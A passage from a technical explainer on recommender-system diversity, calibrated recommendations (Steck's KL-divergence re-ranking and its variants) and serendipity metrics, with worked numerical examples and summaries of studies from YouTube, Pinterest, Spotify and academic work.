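Ziegler and colleagues asked people whether they noticed extra variety and whether they liked it, which engagement figures do not measure. They collected ratings from BookCrossing, a website whose members exchange books. After they removed rarely mentioned books and inactive members, they had 361,349 ratings of 6,708 books by 10,339 people.

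Ziegler and colleagues tested two kinds of collaborative filtering, which makes recommendations from patterns in many people's ratings. User-based filtering finds readers with similar tastes and recommends what they liked. Item-based filtering recommends books whose ratings resemble those of books the reader already likes. They suspected that item-based filtering was especially likely to produce repetitive lists.

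The offline evaluation varied the diversification factor from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Precision started at about 3.6% for both methods and fell as the factor increased, most steeply between 0.2 and 0.4. Recall followed the same pattern. Item-based filtering lost more accuracy but gained more diversity. At factors up to 0.4, no more than three of the ten recommended books changed on average.

They then emailed members a link to a survey, which 2,125 people completed. Each participant saw one of twelve types of list, made by one of the two methods with a factor of 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. That is about 177 people per type. Participants rated the individual books, then answered questions about the whole list, including how much of their reading interests it covered and how satisfied they were with it.

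Ratings of individual books generally fell as the diversification factor rose, as did precision. For item-based filtering, however, satisfaction with the list as a whole rose to a peak near 0.4, then declined, and was below its starting point at 0.9. For user-based filtering, it barely changed, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Without diversification, item-based lists were slightly less popular than user-based ones, but they became more popular at factors of 0.3 to 0.4. Variety probably helped where the original lists were repetitive.

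The peak calls for some caution because Ziegler and colleagues counted it as significant at the 10% level, not the stricter 5% usually used, and average satisfaction for all twelve types lay between 3.0 and 3.6 on a five-point scale. They also gave unrated books a neutral score, which may have blurred differences in the ratings of individual books. So 0.4 is a reasonable place to start testing a similar method, but these results don't establish it as the best value for everyone.

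With item-based filtering, the perceived range of interests jumped to 3.19 at a factor of 0.3 and then hardly rose, even though intra-list similarity kept falling. User-based lists reached about the same level only at 0.9. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that people may stop noticing extra variety after a certain point, or that readers who disliked the individual books may have given the list a lower score for range too. In a regression on all the answers, satisfaction depended on both the ratings of individual books and the perceived range, which together explained about 30% of its variation. Some of that link may exist only because people in a good mood rated everything highly.

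### Setting the trade-off weight

A weight from one method has no fixed meaning in another. The best Θ<sub>F</sub> in the book survey was around 0.4, whereas the best setting in a later YouTube experiment was 0.02. That experiment, by Wang, Soldo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Item Dissimilarities*, used the weight γ as an exponent:

final score = quality score × (probability of satisfying the viewer's current intent)<sup>γ</sup>

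At γ = 0.02, doubling the probability raises a video's final score by only 1.4%, since 2<sup>0.02</sup> ≈ 1.014. The added objective therefore mostly reorders videos with similar quality scores.

Wang and colleagues tested values of γ from 0.005 to 0.04 on live traffic. As γ increased, the number of topics each user watched rose steadily and the predicted relevance of the recommendations fell steadily, so neither measure had a turning point that could guide the choice of γ. The gain in daily YouTube users over the control group peaked near γ = 0.02. Designers can use diversity and accuracy to rule out a setting if another is better on both, but to choose among the rest they also need to measure the outcome that diversity is meant to improve.

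For MMR, a designer can start with a weight of 1/(j + 1) for a user who needs j relevant items, following the rule from Lim and colleagues, provided that relevance and similarity have comparable scales. The designer can then compute diversity and accuracy offline for a range of weights around that value and read some of the lists, since a score can improve for odd reasons such as authors' initials. If a small weight already replaces the most repetitive items, as it did for the item-based book lists, a larger one may reduce accuracy without a benefit that users notice. The designer can then test two or three candidates in a field experiment.

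The experiment has to run long enough to show delayed effects. When Pinterest removed the diversity component from its feed, users saved more images on the first day but fewer than before by the second week, so a one-day test would have led the company to drop a component that was helping.

The gains can be small even at the best setting. At γ = 0.02, YouTube's daily users rose by 0.05%, and a company measure of enjoyment that combines viewing time, surveys and other signals rose by 0.09%. Both changes were statistically significant. For a service with a billion users, a 0.05% increase is 500,000 people, but a service with a few thousand users could not detect an effect that small.

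A single weight may also not suit every user. *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues, 2025) studied a DPP tailored to each user at pass Culture, a French public scheme that helps young people pay for cultural activities and aims to broaden what they do. YouTube's method adapts to each page, using a model that estimates how likely the viewer is to want a channel they have not seen before. Viewers' average appetite for new channels was fairly stable from day to day but varied a lot within a day.

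### What current systems do

Greedy re-ranking is still in use. *Informfully Recommenders*, a research toolkit for news released by Heitz, Li and colleagues (2025), includes MMR as one of its three standard re-rankers. The larger change on commercial platforms is in what the re-ranker compares.

YouTube's newer method compares intents instead of items, so it needs no distance between videos. It starts with the probability that the viewer wants each kind of video, fills the first place, and then updates the probabilities as if the viewer had rejected that video. Suppose the viewer wants an unfamiliar channel with probability 0.6 and a familiar one with probability 0.4, and the first video is from an unfamiliar channel. If a viewer who wants an unfamiliar channel would enjoy that video half the time, and one who wants a familiar channel never would, a rejection lowers the 0.6 to 0.3 / (0.3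 + 0.4) = 0.43 by Bayes' rule. A familiar channel is then the better choice for second place. This is hedging in the sense of the previous section.

In early 2025, Pinterest replaced its DPP with sliding spectrum decomposition. *Sliding Spectrum Decomposition for Diversified Recommendation* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for feeds that people scroll through. Pinterest's version moves a window down the feed. At each position, it finds the main themes in the similarities among nearby items and tracks how much exposure each theme has had. A candidate's score is its relevance minus a penalty for belonging to overexposed themes. For example, if the feed has just shown several kitchens, another kitchen with a relevance of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.3 scores 0.5, and loses to a garden with a relevance of 0.7 and a penalty of 0.1, which scores 0.6. The algorithm still chooses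 items greedily, but it runs faster than the DPP and avoids some of its numerical failures.

The extra speed let Pinterest use more kinds of similarity. Its DPP had relied mainly on category labels and on vectors learned from the links between images. The new system also compares the images' appearance and accompanying text. In late 2025, the company added codes that describe each image from general to specific, and a penalty for showing too many images whose codes begin the same way. He and colleagues explain that vectors capture how close two images are but don't always represent categories consistently.

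Another approach, used in *CAViaR* (2023), is to learn how low diversity in a set of videos affects engagement with each one, and adjust the scores accordingly instead of applying a fixed rule. In an A/B test, engagement rose by 1.7% and daily users by 1.5%. These gains are far larger than YouTube's, but CAViaR's baseline scored each video separately, while YouTube added its method to a system that already optimised the whole page.

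Generative recommenders could make the separate re-ranking step unnecessary. In the narrow sense of the term, these models produce recommendations directly, without first scoring every candidate. If a model generates a list one item at a time, each choice can depend on the earlier ones, so the model could learn to avoid repetition without a distance formula. But training it only to predict the next click does not specifically encourage variety. *Multi-Objective Recommendation in the Era of Generative AI* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey that defines the term more broadly, found that most work on generative recommenders still concentrates on accuracy and that research on diversity and similar goals is at an early stage. Pinterest is developing a generative model that would compose the final set of items in one step, but the system it described in 2026 still chose them one by one.

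## Matching a list to the user's past interests

A calibrated list has the same mix of categories as the user's history, so each user gets a different target. The standard method, from Steck's *Calibrated Recommendations* (2018), measures how far the list's mix is from the user's past mix, then re-ranks the candidates to reduce the difference.

### Scoring the mismatch

The method starts with a target distribution, p(g|u), which is the share of each genre g in the history of user u:

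p(g|u) = Σ w<sub>i</sub> p(g|i) / Σ w<sub>i</sub>

The sums run over the films in the history. The term p(g|i) is the fraction of film i that belongs to genre g, so a romantic comedy usually counts as half romance and half comedy. The weight w<sub>i</sub> lets some plays, such as recent ones, count more than others. Applying the same formula to the recommended films gives the realised distribution, q(g|u), where the weights can depend on rank. Steck gave every film equal weight in his experiments.

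The difference between the two is their Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, using natural logarithms:

C<sub>KL</sub> = Σ p(g|u) log( p(g|u) / q̃(g|u) )

Here q̃ is a smoothed version of q. Without smoothing, the divergence would be infinite whenever the list lacked a genre that the user had watched. Steck therefore mixes a little of the target into the list's distribution:

q̃(g|u) = (1 − α) q(g|u) + α p(g|u), with α = 0.01

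Take the viewer whose history is 70% romance and 30% action. For a list of ten romances, q̃ is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.997 for romance and 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 for action. The score is

0.7 log(0.7/0.997) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.003) = −0.25 + 1.38 = 1.13

A list with eight romances and two action films scores 0.0275, and one with seven romances and three action films scores 0. The all-romance list's penalty comes almost entirely from the missing action films, and its size depends on the smoothing parameter α. With α = 0.001, that list would score 1.82, so scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same smoothing.

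Steck chose KL divergence partly because it is sensitive to errors in small interests. With two genres, recommending one 1% of the time when the user watches it 2% of the time produces about twenty times as much divergence as recommending it 49% of the time when the user watches it 50% of the time. KL divergence also penalises errors towards an even split less than errors away from it. For the 70:30 viewer, a 6:4 list scores 0.0212, slightly better than the 8:2 list, although each has one film in the wrong genre.

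### Building the list

The re-ranker looks for the list that maximises

(1 − λ) × (sum of relevance scores) − λ × C<sub>KL</sub>

It works greedily, like maximal marginal relevance, adding the film that raises this total most at each step. Suppose every romance has a relevance score of 0.8 and every action film 0.6. At λ = 0.5, a romance takes first place and an action film second, because the action film cuts the divergence from 1.13 to 0.08, which outweighs the 0.2 loss of relevance. After that, choosing an action film over a romance never lowers the divergence by as much as 0.2, so romances fill the other eight places. At λ = 0.99, action films take the second, fifth and ninth places, and the list reaches a 7:3 ratio of romances to action films.

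A moderate weight can therefore stop an interest from disappearing without giving it its full share. Steck, who considers calibration a crucial property of a list, recommends a rather large λ and used 0.99 by default. As with other re-rankers, the right value depends on the scale of the relevance scores. It also depends on the candidate set, since re-ranking cannot add action films if the first stage retrieved none. In their 2025 survey of calibration research, Da Silva and Jannach found that researchers most often use 100 candidates.

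Finding the best possible list is computationally hard, so Steck gives a guarantee for the greedy one. He shows that the greedy method makes the same choice at each step as it would for a related submodular function, meaning one where a film adds no more to a long list than to a shorter part of that list. By a classic theorem, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value for such functions. The guarantee also holds for the first few films alone, which is useful if users must scroll to see the rest.

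The guarantee covers only the related function, which omits two constant terms of the KL divergence, so it does not put the list's miscalibration within a fixed percentage of the minimum. Kleinberg and colleagues add that a KL-based objective can be positive or negative, so "63% of the best value" has no clear meaning. The proof also requires every position in the list to have equal weight.

### The cost in accuracy

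Steck tested the method on the MovieLens 20 Million ratings, hiding 1% of the plays. These are the averages for the top 10 and top 50 recommendations:

| λ | Recall, top 10 | C<sub>KL</sub>, top 10 | Recall, top 50 | C<sub>KL</sub>, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.677 | 0.464 | 0.185 |
| 0.2 | 0.209 | 0.465 | 0.464 | 0.171 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 | 0.464 | 0.141 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.128 | 0.463 | 0.092 |
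| 0.95 | 0.121 | 0.065 | 0.453 | 0.037 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.417 | 0.009 |
| 0.999 | 0.082 | 0.054 | 0.339 | 0.005 |

Much of the miscalibration can be removed with little loss of recall. At λ = 0.5, miscalibration of the top ten falls by 60% and recall by only 5%. At λ = 0.99, miscalibration is 92% lower, but recall has fallen by more than half. Raising λ further only reduces recall, because ten films can only roughly match a mix of up to 19 genres. Lists of 50 can match the mix more closely, and at λ = 0.95 their miscalibration falls by 80% while recall falls by about 2%.

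Steck suggests starting with a small λ and increasing it further down the list, so that the top stays close to the original ranking and items matching the user's lesser interests appear lower. This protects accuracy in the top ten, but it puts those items where users are least likely to look.

Using genres may cause part of the loss of accuracy. Kaya and Bridge (2019), in *A Comparison of Calibrated and Intent-Aware Recommendations*, replaced them with subprofiles, which are groups of items in a user's history that tend to appeal to the same people. They tested both versions on MovieLens data and the listening records of about 376,000 people. Calibrating by genre lowered precision at many settings. Calibrating by subprofile kept precision above the original ranking's for every λ on music, and for λ below 0.7 on films. A likely reason is that any action film counts towards genre calibration,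 whereas subprofiles favour films similar to those the user watched. But subprofiles are harder than genres to explain to users or editors.

### Choosing another distance

KL divergence is not the only way to compare two distributions. Jensen-Shannon divergence, also common in this field, compares each distribution with the average of the two. Squared Hellinger distance is 1 − Σ √(p × q). Total variation is the share of the list that would have to change to match the target. None of these needs smoothing. For the 70:30 viewer, they give:

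| Romance : action | KL (α = 0.01) | Jensen-Shannon | Squared Hellinger | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:0 | 1.134 | 0.117 | 0.163 | 0.30 |
| 8:2 | 0.0275 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.10 |
| 7:3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6:4 | 0.0212 | 0.0055 | 0.0055 | 0.10 |

All four measures rank the all-romance list last, but by different margins. Its KL divergence is 41 times that of the 8:2 list, while its total variation is only three times as large. KL divergence is better suited to keeping small interests from vanishing. Total variation is easier to explain and to use in exact optimisation, because it is built from simple differences.

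Da Silva and Jannach describe a benchmark of 57 distance measures on film data in which four little-known ones, including Vicis Emanon 2 and Additive Chi, consistently did best. This is a reason to try less common measures, but the test was offline and does not show that viewers would prefer the resulting lists.

### Which part of the past to match

A target based on a whole history can be out of date. Suppose the 70:30 viewer's latest 20 plays were 15 action films and 5 romances. If each of these 20 plays counts four times, romance has a weight of 65 + 20 = 85 and action has a weight of 15 + 60 = 75, so the target becomes 53:47.

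The right period of history to use depends on how fast tastes change. In *Beyond Static Calibration*, Lin, Mansoury and colleagues (2024) trained recommenders on progressively longer histories. Recommendations were best calibrated with the latest five days of data on a short-video app and the latest three and a half years on the book site Goodreads. For books, the differences between periods were smaller, and accuracy kept improving beyond the period that was best for calibration. The study included only very active users, 1,411 for videos and 865 for books. Five days might contain too few plays to estimate an occasional user's tastes.

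Spotify's home page now predicts which mix of podcasts and music to aim for, rather than taking that mix directly from past listening. Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2025) explain in *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* that listeners' appetite for each changes with the time of day and the day of the week. For each of a set of possible mixes, a neural network estimates how likely the user is to stream something from the resulting page, given the user's past listening, the time and the device. The system picks the most promising mix and builds the page with Steck's greedy method. Spotify adopted the system in March 2025, after it outperformed calibration to the previous 90 days in a live test.

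Steck's target represents the user's interests in proportion, whether or not that increases use, while Spotify's is the mix most likely to produce a stream. If a listener's smaller interest rarely led to a stream, Spotify's system could drop it entirely and still match its target perfectly.

### Calibrating for popularity

Designers can also match the popularity of the items a user chose in the past. Calibrated popularity, which Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues introduced in 2021, sorts items into popular, middling and niche groups and uses the user's past share of each group as the target. For someone whose plays were 20% hits, 30% middling and 50% niche, the ideal list of ten would have two hits, three middling items and five niche ones. Da Silva and Jannach trace the idea to a 2011 method by Oh and colleagues, which predates Steck's paper and measured the mismatch by the amount of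 "work" needed to turn one distribution into the other.

The usual metric for this method is the Jensen-Shannon divergence across the three groups. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) shows that this metric misses important differences. For a listener whose history is 40% hits, 20% middling and 40% niche, a 50:20:30 list and a 30:20:50 list get the same score, though the first has too many hits and the second too few. The metric also ignores differences within a group. If "hits" covers everything from a modest success to the most-played song in the world, a fan of modest successes could get only global hits and the score would still be perfect.

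Schirmer and colleagues propose comparing the quantiles of the two popularity distributions instead of three broad groups. They also adjust the recommender itself instead of re-ranking its output. They find a direction in the model's internal representations that corresponds to popularity, and shift each user's representation along it by an amount that depends on that user's mismatch. In tests on several datasets, this improved the match and preserved recommendation quality.

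Popularity calibration can help lesser-known creators, but only through users who already like niche items. For a listener who has played only hits, the target is a list made up entirely of hits. A platform that wants to guarantee creators some attention also needs an exposure objective.

Steck's formula can calibrate for several properties at once, such as genre, language and the split between films and series, by giving each a separate penalty with its own λ. *Understanding Distribution Structure on Calibrated Recommendation Systems* (Corrêa da Silva, Boaventura and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage alternative by Souza and Manzato that re-ranks for popularity and then for genre. The genre stage could undo part of the popularity stage if, say, most of the available westerns were obscure.

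### Exact solutions and the order of the list

Greedy selection never revises an early choice, so researchers have looked for methods that find the best list. Abdollahpouri, Nazari and colleagues (2023) treated calibration as a minimum-cost flow problem, the problem of sending a fixed number of units through a network at the lowest total cost. The Spotify Research blog post *Users’ Interests are Multi-Faceted* (2023) introduced the method.

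In a simplified network for the 70:30 viewer, ten units, one for each place in the list, flow from the user to the genres and then to individual films. Seven units can pass through romance and three through action without penalty, and any further unit through either genre adds a penalty. Each film accepts one unit, with a smaller penalty if the film is more relevant. The flow with the lowest total penalty gives the best balance of relevance and calibration, and standard algorithms find it exactly. This network could not handle a film that is half romance and half action, because each unit passes through only one genre.

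Sources disagree about how fast minimum-cost flow is. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (2026) calls it efficient and exact, but da Silva and Jannach cite an analysis of four methods in which it was the slowest. An integer-programming method was faster, and Steck's greedy selection was among the fastest. Both assessments can be right, because an algorithm that is efficient in theory can still be too slow for a busy service. Feijer and colleagues judged that both flow and integer programming might be impractical for Spotify's more than 600 million users, and kept the greedy method.

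These methods mostly choose a set of items, but the order matters too. If a list has seven romances followed by three action films, romances make up 70% of the items but get 80% of the attention when positions are weighted by the rank discount used in nDCG. With the action films in second, fifth and ninth place, as in the earlier example, the romances get 71%.

*ExCalibR* (Shivaswamy, 2023), a paper from Netflix, includes these attention weights in an exact method. The method uses linear programming to find the best probability of placing each film in each position, then converts the probabilities into a set of rankings and shows one at random. The mix is right on average, even if no single ranking could achieve it. For example, if a screen has room for one film, the 70:30 viewer would see a romance on 70% of visits and an action film on 30%. In the paper's experiments, this method gave a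 better trade-off between relevance and calibration than greedy selection.

Kleinberg and colleagues object to relying on averages, because a user who gets a badly balanced list may leave before later visits even it out. They cite a study in which, after a single session of about 15 minutes, people's opinions of a recommender differed with the quality of its results. That study varied quality in general rather than calibration, so it supports the concern only indirectly.

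They instead aim to calibrate each list and measure success as the overlap Σ √(p × q), which is 1 for a perfect match. If every film has one genre and attention declines down the list, greedy selection achieves at least two-thirds of the best possible overlap. For films with mixed genres, a more complex algorithm guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible overlap. These results are valuable in theory because Steck's guarantee did not cover ordered lists, but they give a designer little assurance. A list of ten romances has an overlap of √0.7 = 0.84 with the 70:30 target, so even the list that calibration is meant to prevent would satisfy the two-thirds guarantee. Greedy selection will usually do much better than its worst case, but the paper does not test this on real data.

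### How much of this researchers have tested

Da Silva and Jannach searched for papers on calibration in May 2025 and reviewed 53, of which 51 had appeared since Steck's. About 58% proposed a technical method, and 88% relied on offline tests. Those tests almost always used film data, mostly a version of MovieLens. The survey found only one field test, and Spotify has since published another.

The offline evidence also has gaps. About 27% of the papers did not explain how they split their data for training and testing, which makes the results hard to reproduce. No study had compared most of the methods under the same conditions. Nearly all papers reported averages across users, which can hide users whose lists became less accurate or even less calibrated. So there is good evidence that re-ranking can bring a list closer to a chosen target, but much less evidence about which method is best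 or whether users benefit.

### When the past is a poor guide

Calibration can make lists less varied. For someone who has watched only romances, the perfectly calibrated list contains only romances, and re-ranking would remove any documentary the original system had included. The problem is limited to very narrow histories, because KL divergence penalizes leaving out even small interests. In a two-genre history, 2% of plays is enough for the second genre to get one place in ten.

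If a viewer has watched only romances, calibration sets a romance-only target. Whether this matters depends on the list's purpose. If the aim is to hedge across possible interests, and the viewer really wants only romance, other genres waste space. If the aim is discovery or relief from boredom, calibration alone is the wrong objective. It can still be combined with a diversity objective, since a romance-only target does not determine which romances to show. A history may also be narrow only because it is short. Three romances are weak evidence of a new user's tastes, so a system should give such a history less weight. Shivaswamy suggests a uniform or other preset target for users with no history.

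A more serious objection is that the recommender partly shapes the history, because people can only play what they come across. At Spotify, Feijer and colleagues found the historical data heavily skewed towards music. That skew could reflect listeners' preferences, the prominence the app had given to music, or both, but calibrating to the history treats all of it as preference.

Calibration could narrow a user's viewing. Suppose a viewer plays 50% of the romances and 40% of the action films that the system offers, and watches nothing else. If the system offers equal numbers of each, 56% of the plays are romances. Calibrating to those plays means offering 56% romance, which raises romance to 61% of plays in the next round. After ten rounds of calibrating to the latest plays, romance makes up 92% of viewing. Calibrating to a longer history slows the drift but does not reverse it, and it makes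 the target less up to date.

Calibration may still preserve more variety than ranking by relevance alone, which could remove action films immediately. Real viewers also find films through friends, reviews and search. But calibration itself cannot recover an interest that earlier recommendations suppressed.

Steck acknowledges that calibrated lists may keep users in a filter bubble. His remedy is to mix the target with a prior, p<sub>0</sub>, that gives every genre some weight:

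p̄(g|u) = β p<sub>0</sub>(g) + (1 − β) p(g|u)

The prior could be uniform or the average mix across all users, and β sets its influence. In the calculation above, a uniform prior with β = 0.1 would stop the drift when romance made up 80% of the films offered. The list would still include action films, but its romance share would be far above the 56% that the viewer chose when both genres were offered equally.

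The prior has less effect on genres the user has never watched. With 19 genres, as in MovieLens, and a uniform prior with β = 0.1, each of the 17 genres new to the 70:30 viewer has a target of about 0.5%, which is too small to put any of them in a list of ten. If each film has one genre, the list with the lowest KL divergence still has seven romances and three action films. Replacing a romance with a film from a new genre lowers the divergence only when β reaches about 0.24. Longer lists and films with several genres make it easier for a new genre to appear. A designer who wants a new genre in every short list would do better to reserve a place for it.

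Steck recommends the prior for practical use but left it out of his experiments. Kaya and Bridge tested it with the average user's mix as p<sub>0</sub>. It raised diversity slightly but worsened precision and calibration, and they judged it uncompetitive with simpler forms of calibration. Their result is inconclusive because offline tests undervalue methods meant to go beyond a user's history.

The prior also adds the same mix whatever the user has been shown, so someone who ignored fifty westerns gets the same share of westerns added as someone who was never shown one. To tell these users apart, a system needs to record what it offered as well as what people played, and sometimes offer something different. Spotify's system tries a randomly chosen mix 1.5% of the time. Its engineers found that choosing mixes close to the listener's past mix trained the model better than choosing uniformly,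 because pages far from past tastes usually got no response. But the system then learns least about the interests furthest from the user's history.

Other researchers take part or all of the target from outside the user's history. Da Silva and Jannach describe a method that combines the user's past mix with a system-wide target set by experts, and *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* aligns recommendations with wider aims across all users. The same mathematics works, but the platform has to justify its chosen mix because it can no longer point to the user's past choices.

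## Defining and measuring serendipity

A calibrated list stays close to what the user already watches, so designers who want to aid discovery aim for serendipity. A serendipitous item is both unexpected and valuable. Logs record neither quality directly, and a click doesn't show whether the item surprised the user or whether they would have found it anyway.

### Novelty, unexpectedness and serendipity

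An item can be new to someone without surprising them, and it can surprise them without being good. For *What Is Serendipity?*, Binst, Michiels and Smets (2025) interviewed 17 people in Belgium about recommendations they remembered. One woman had found series she had never heard of in the genre she likes to watch, which were novel but hardly unexpected. Another said that Netflix often puts atypical titles at the top of her screen and that some are really bad. Those were unexpected but not valuable. A man found moccasin-style shoes on the fashion site Zalando, a style he would never have bought on his own. He bought them and was very happy with them, so that recommendation was serendipitous.

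Offline studies often treat novelty as the opposite of popularity:

novelty(i) = −log<sub>2</sub>(share of users who have watched film i)

A film that half of all users have watched has a novelty score of 1, and a film that 0.1% have watched has a score of about 10. The score is the same for every user, so an obscure western counts as novel even for an expert on westerns.

Unexpectedness is usually relative to the user's history. A measure by Marius Kaminskas and Derek Bridge uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares the share of users who watched both of two films with the share that chance would produce:

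PMI(i, j) = log<sub>2</sub>( p(i, j) / (p(i) × p(j)) )

If 10% of users watched each of two films, we would expect 1% to have watched both by chance. If 4% watched both, the PMI is 2, and recommending one film to someone who watched the other is unsurprising. If only 0.25% watched both, the PMI is −2, and the recommendation is unexpected. Neither formula accounts for whether the user would like the film.

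### The standard offline formula

Mouzhi Ge, Carla Delgado-Battenfeld and Dietmar Jannach added value in 2010 with a measure that Binst and Smets (2026), in *The Serendiptionnaire*, count among the most frequently used. It compares the list with the output of a simple baseline recommender, often one that just picks popular items. Anything the baseline would also have recommended counts as expected. In its usual form, the score is

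serendipity = (useful items in the list that the baseline did not recommend) / (all items in the list)

Suppose a list has ten films, whose popularity ranks in the catalogue are 2, 5, 8, 9, 14, 22, 31, 47, 120 and 600. The viewer turns out to like six of them, ranked 2, 5, 8, 14, 22 and 120. The films ranked 5, 14, 22 and 47 are romances, and all four are among the ten most popular romances. Three reasonable baselines then give these scores:

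| Baseline | Unexpected films, by rank | Useful ones among them | Serendipity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most popular films | 14, 22, 31, 47, 120, 600 | 14, 22, 120 | 0.3 |
| Fifty most popular films | 120, 600 | 120 | 0.1 |
| Ten most popular romances | 2, 8, 9, 31, 120, 600 | 2, 8, 120 | 0.3 |

Lengthening the popularity baseline from ten films to fifty cuts the score by two-thirds, although the list and the viewer haven't changed. The first and third baselines both give a score of 0.3, but from different films. With the third, the second most popular film in the catalogue counts as serendipitous. With no baseline, the score would be 0.6, which is the list's precision, so a weak baseline can make an ordinary accurate system look serendipitous.

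Studies differ in which items they count as expected. *A Universal Framework for Offline Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Tokutake, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) describes a metric that treats the 50 most popular and the 50 most highly rated items as expected for everyone. Another approach treats the items a user has already rated, and anything similar to them, as expected. *User Validation of Recommendation Serendipity Metrics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that metrics based on the user's own profile estimated unexpectedness better than metrics based on popularity.

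The other half of the formula, usefulness, has the usual weakness of offline evaluation. It gives no credit for recommending films that the user would have loved but never came across, even though these are the films a serendipitous system should find.

### How users describe serendipity

Binst, Michiels and Smets wanted to define serendipity using people's experience rather than logged data. They concluded that it occurs when someone unintentionally encounters content that feels fortuitous, refreshing and enriching. All three qualities are necessary, but each can take several forms.

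An encounter is fortuitous if the item was unexpected, was hard for the user to find alone, or met a need the user hadn't recognised. One man wanted to see the film *Avatar* because of its publicity, and also came across the series *One Piece*, which he barely knew. Both were new to him and suited his taste, but only *One Piece* felt serendipitous, because he would have found *Avatar* without help.

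Content is refreshing if it is new, differs from what the user normally consumes, or revives an old interest. For example, one man heard a Taylor Swift song he used to like in a TikTok trend, then started collecting her records and travelled to one of her concerts. A formula based on popularity would give that recommendation no credit, and a novelty measure would score it low.

Enriching content might make people curious, inspire them, move them or solve a problem for them. Interviewees contrasted it with feeds that left them feeling worse. One had liked a few sad posts during a difficult time, and his Instagram page soon filled with depressing ones.

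Many papers require a serendipitous item to be both relevant, which they measure as similarity to the user's history, and unexpected, which they measure as distance from it. Binst and colleagues argue that these papers mix two kinds of serendipity, one that broadens a person's taste and one that deepens it. The interviews include both, which helps explain the apparent contradiction. The moccasins broadened one man's taste. Another man discovered a new wave band from Belarus through Spotify, which deepened a taste he already had and led to yearly trips to a festival. A system built for one kind of serendipity could fail at the other.

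Since all three qualities are necessary, Binst and colleagues also object to metrics that add components together. One existing metric gives relevance a weight of 0.7 and unexpectedness 0.3. An item with perfect relevance and no unexpectedness scores 0.7 and beats an item with 0.6 on both. Setting a minimum for each component prevents a high score on one from making up for the absence of another.

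The definition is based on interviews with only 17 people, ten of whom were in their twenties. The researchers also assumed that serendipity had to be unintentional, so the interviews did not test this requirement. Binst and Smets have since dropped it.

### The Serendiptionnaire

Binst and Smets turned the framework into a questionnaire to measure the experience directly. Respondents use a platform as normal, then rate statements that begin "I encountered" on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements include "something that surprised me", "something different from my typical preferences" and "something that stimulated my curiosity". They form 14 scales, each measuring one condition, such as unexpected, unusual or useful.

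Researchers first decide which kind of serendipity they want to study, and include only the scales for that kind rather than all 14. Taste-broadening serendipity, for example, requires unusual content, intriguing content and at least one fortuitous condition. The score for a scale is the respondent's highest answer on any of its positive questionnaire items, and the condition is present if that answer is at least "somewhat agree". Someone who strongly agrees that an item was unexpected and unusual, but neither agrees nor disagrees that it was intriguing, has not experienced taste-broadening serendipity.

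Binst and Smets validated the wording of their questions through 27 cognitive interviews, in which people think aloud as they answer so that researchers can spot misunderstandings. They held three rounds of nine interviews and revised the questions after each round. The participants varied in age, education, country of birth and level of English. The interviews revealed problems that a statistical analysis might have missed. Several people didn't understand "novel" or "intrigued". One respondent agreed that he had seen something that might have a negative impact on his life, explaining that there was a lot of US news and his salary was in dollars. The item was meant to measure whether seeing the post itself had harmed him, so the researchers removed it.

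These interviews show that people mostly understand the statements as intended, but not that the scores predict anything. Binst and Smets did not run a factor analysis, which would test whether the answers group into the three proposed components. They also did not measure satisfaction, so how the components relate to it is still unknown. They argue that Cronbach's alpha, a common check that the items in a scale agree, does not apply because surprise at a post's content and surprise at seeing it at all are alternative ways to meet the same condition.

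The scoring rule can also be too lenient. The four fortuitous scales contain ten positive statements, and somewhat agreeing with one is enough, which almost anyone could do after ten minutes of scrolling. The risk is greatest when the questions cover a whole session, since a respondent might have one post in mind for "unexpected" and another for "intriguing". Binst and Smets therefore advise researchers to specify what the respondent is judging, usually a single recommendation, and to pilot the adapted questions.

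### Whether serendipity matters to users

*How Serendipity Improves User Satisfaction with Recommendations?* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2019) is the largest early study to connect serendipity with satisfaction. The researchers surveyed 3,039 users of Taobao, a Chinese shopping app, in December 2017 and January 2018, and kept 2,348 responses after removing invalid ones and outliers. Each participant rated one recommended product for relevance, novelty, unexpectedness, timeliness and several other qualities. To measure serendipity, participants rated whether the product was "a pleasant surprise", which is a common word in Chinese.

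Serendipity had the strongest link to satisfaction, with a standardised coefficient of 0.31. On five-point scales, among people who gave the same ratings for relevance, timeliness and novelty, those who rated the product about 1.5 points higher as a pleasant surprise tended to be about 0.35 points more satisfied. The coefficients were 0.28 for timeliness, 0.27 for relevance and 0.08 for novelty. Serendipity also had a direct link to the intention to buy (0.16) and an indirect one through satisfaction (0.31 × 0.31 ≈ 0.10).

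Timeliness was the best predictor of a pleasant surprise (0.37), ahead of relevance (0.26), unexpectedness (0.23) and novelty (0.18). The standard offline formula has no term for timeliness, even though a camera that suits someone's taste may be a poor recommendation the week after they have bought one.

Chen and colleagues describe these links as causal, but the same people answered all the questions at the same time, so someone in a good mood may have rated everything highly. The comparison between algorithms gives firmer evidence, because each participant was randomly assigned a product from one of four algorithms. The one designed for serendipity used the order of people's clicks to find connections between products in different categories. Its recommendations scored highest on serendipity, satisfaction and intention to buy. They also scored highest on relevance and timeliness, so the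 study can't show how much of the gain came from surprise.

The simplest algorithm recommended the product with the most clicks on the platform. Users rated its recommendations the most unexpected and the least satisfying. This result undermines the usual baseline for the offline formula, which assumes that people expect popular items. A bestselling kitchen gadget, for example, can be unexpected to someone who never cooks.

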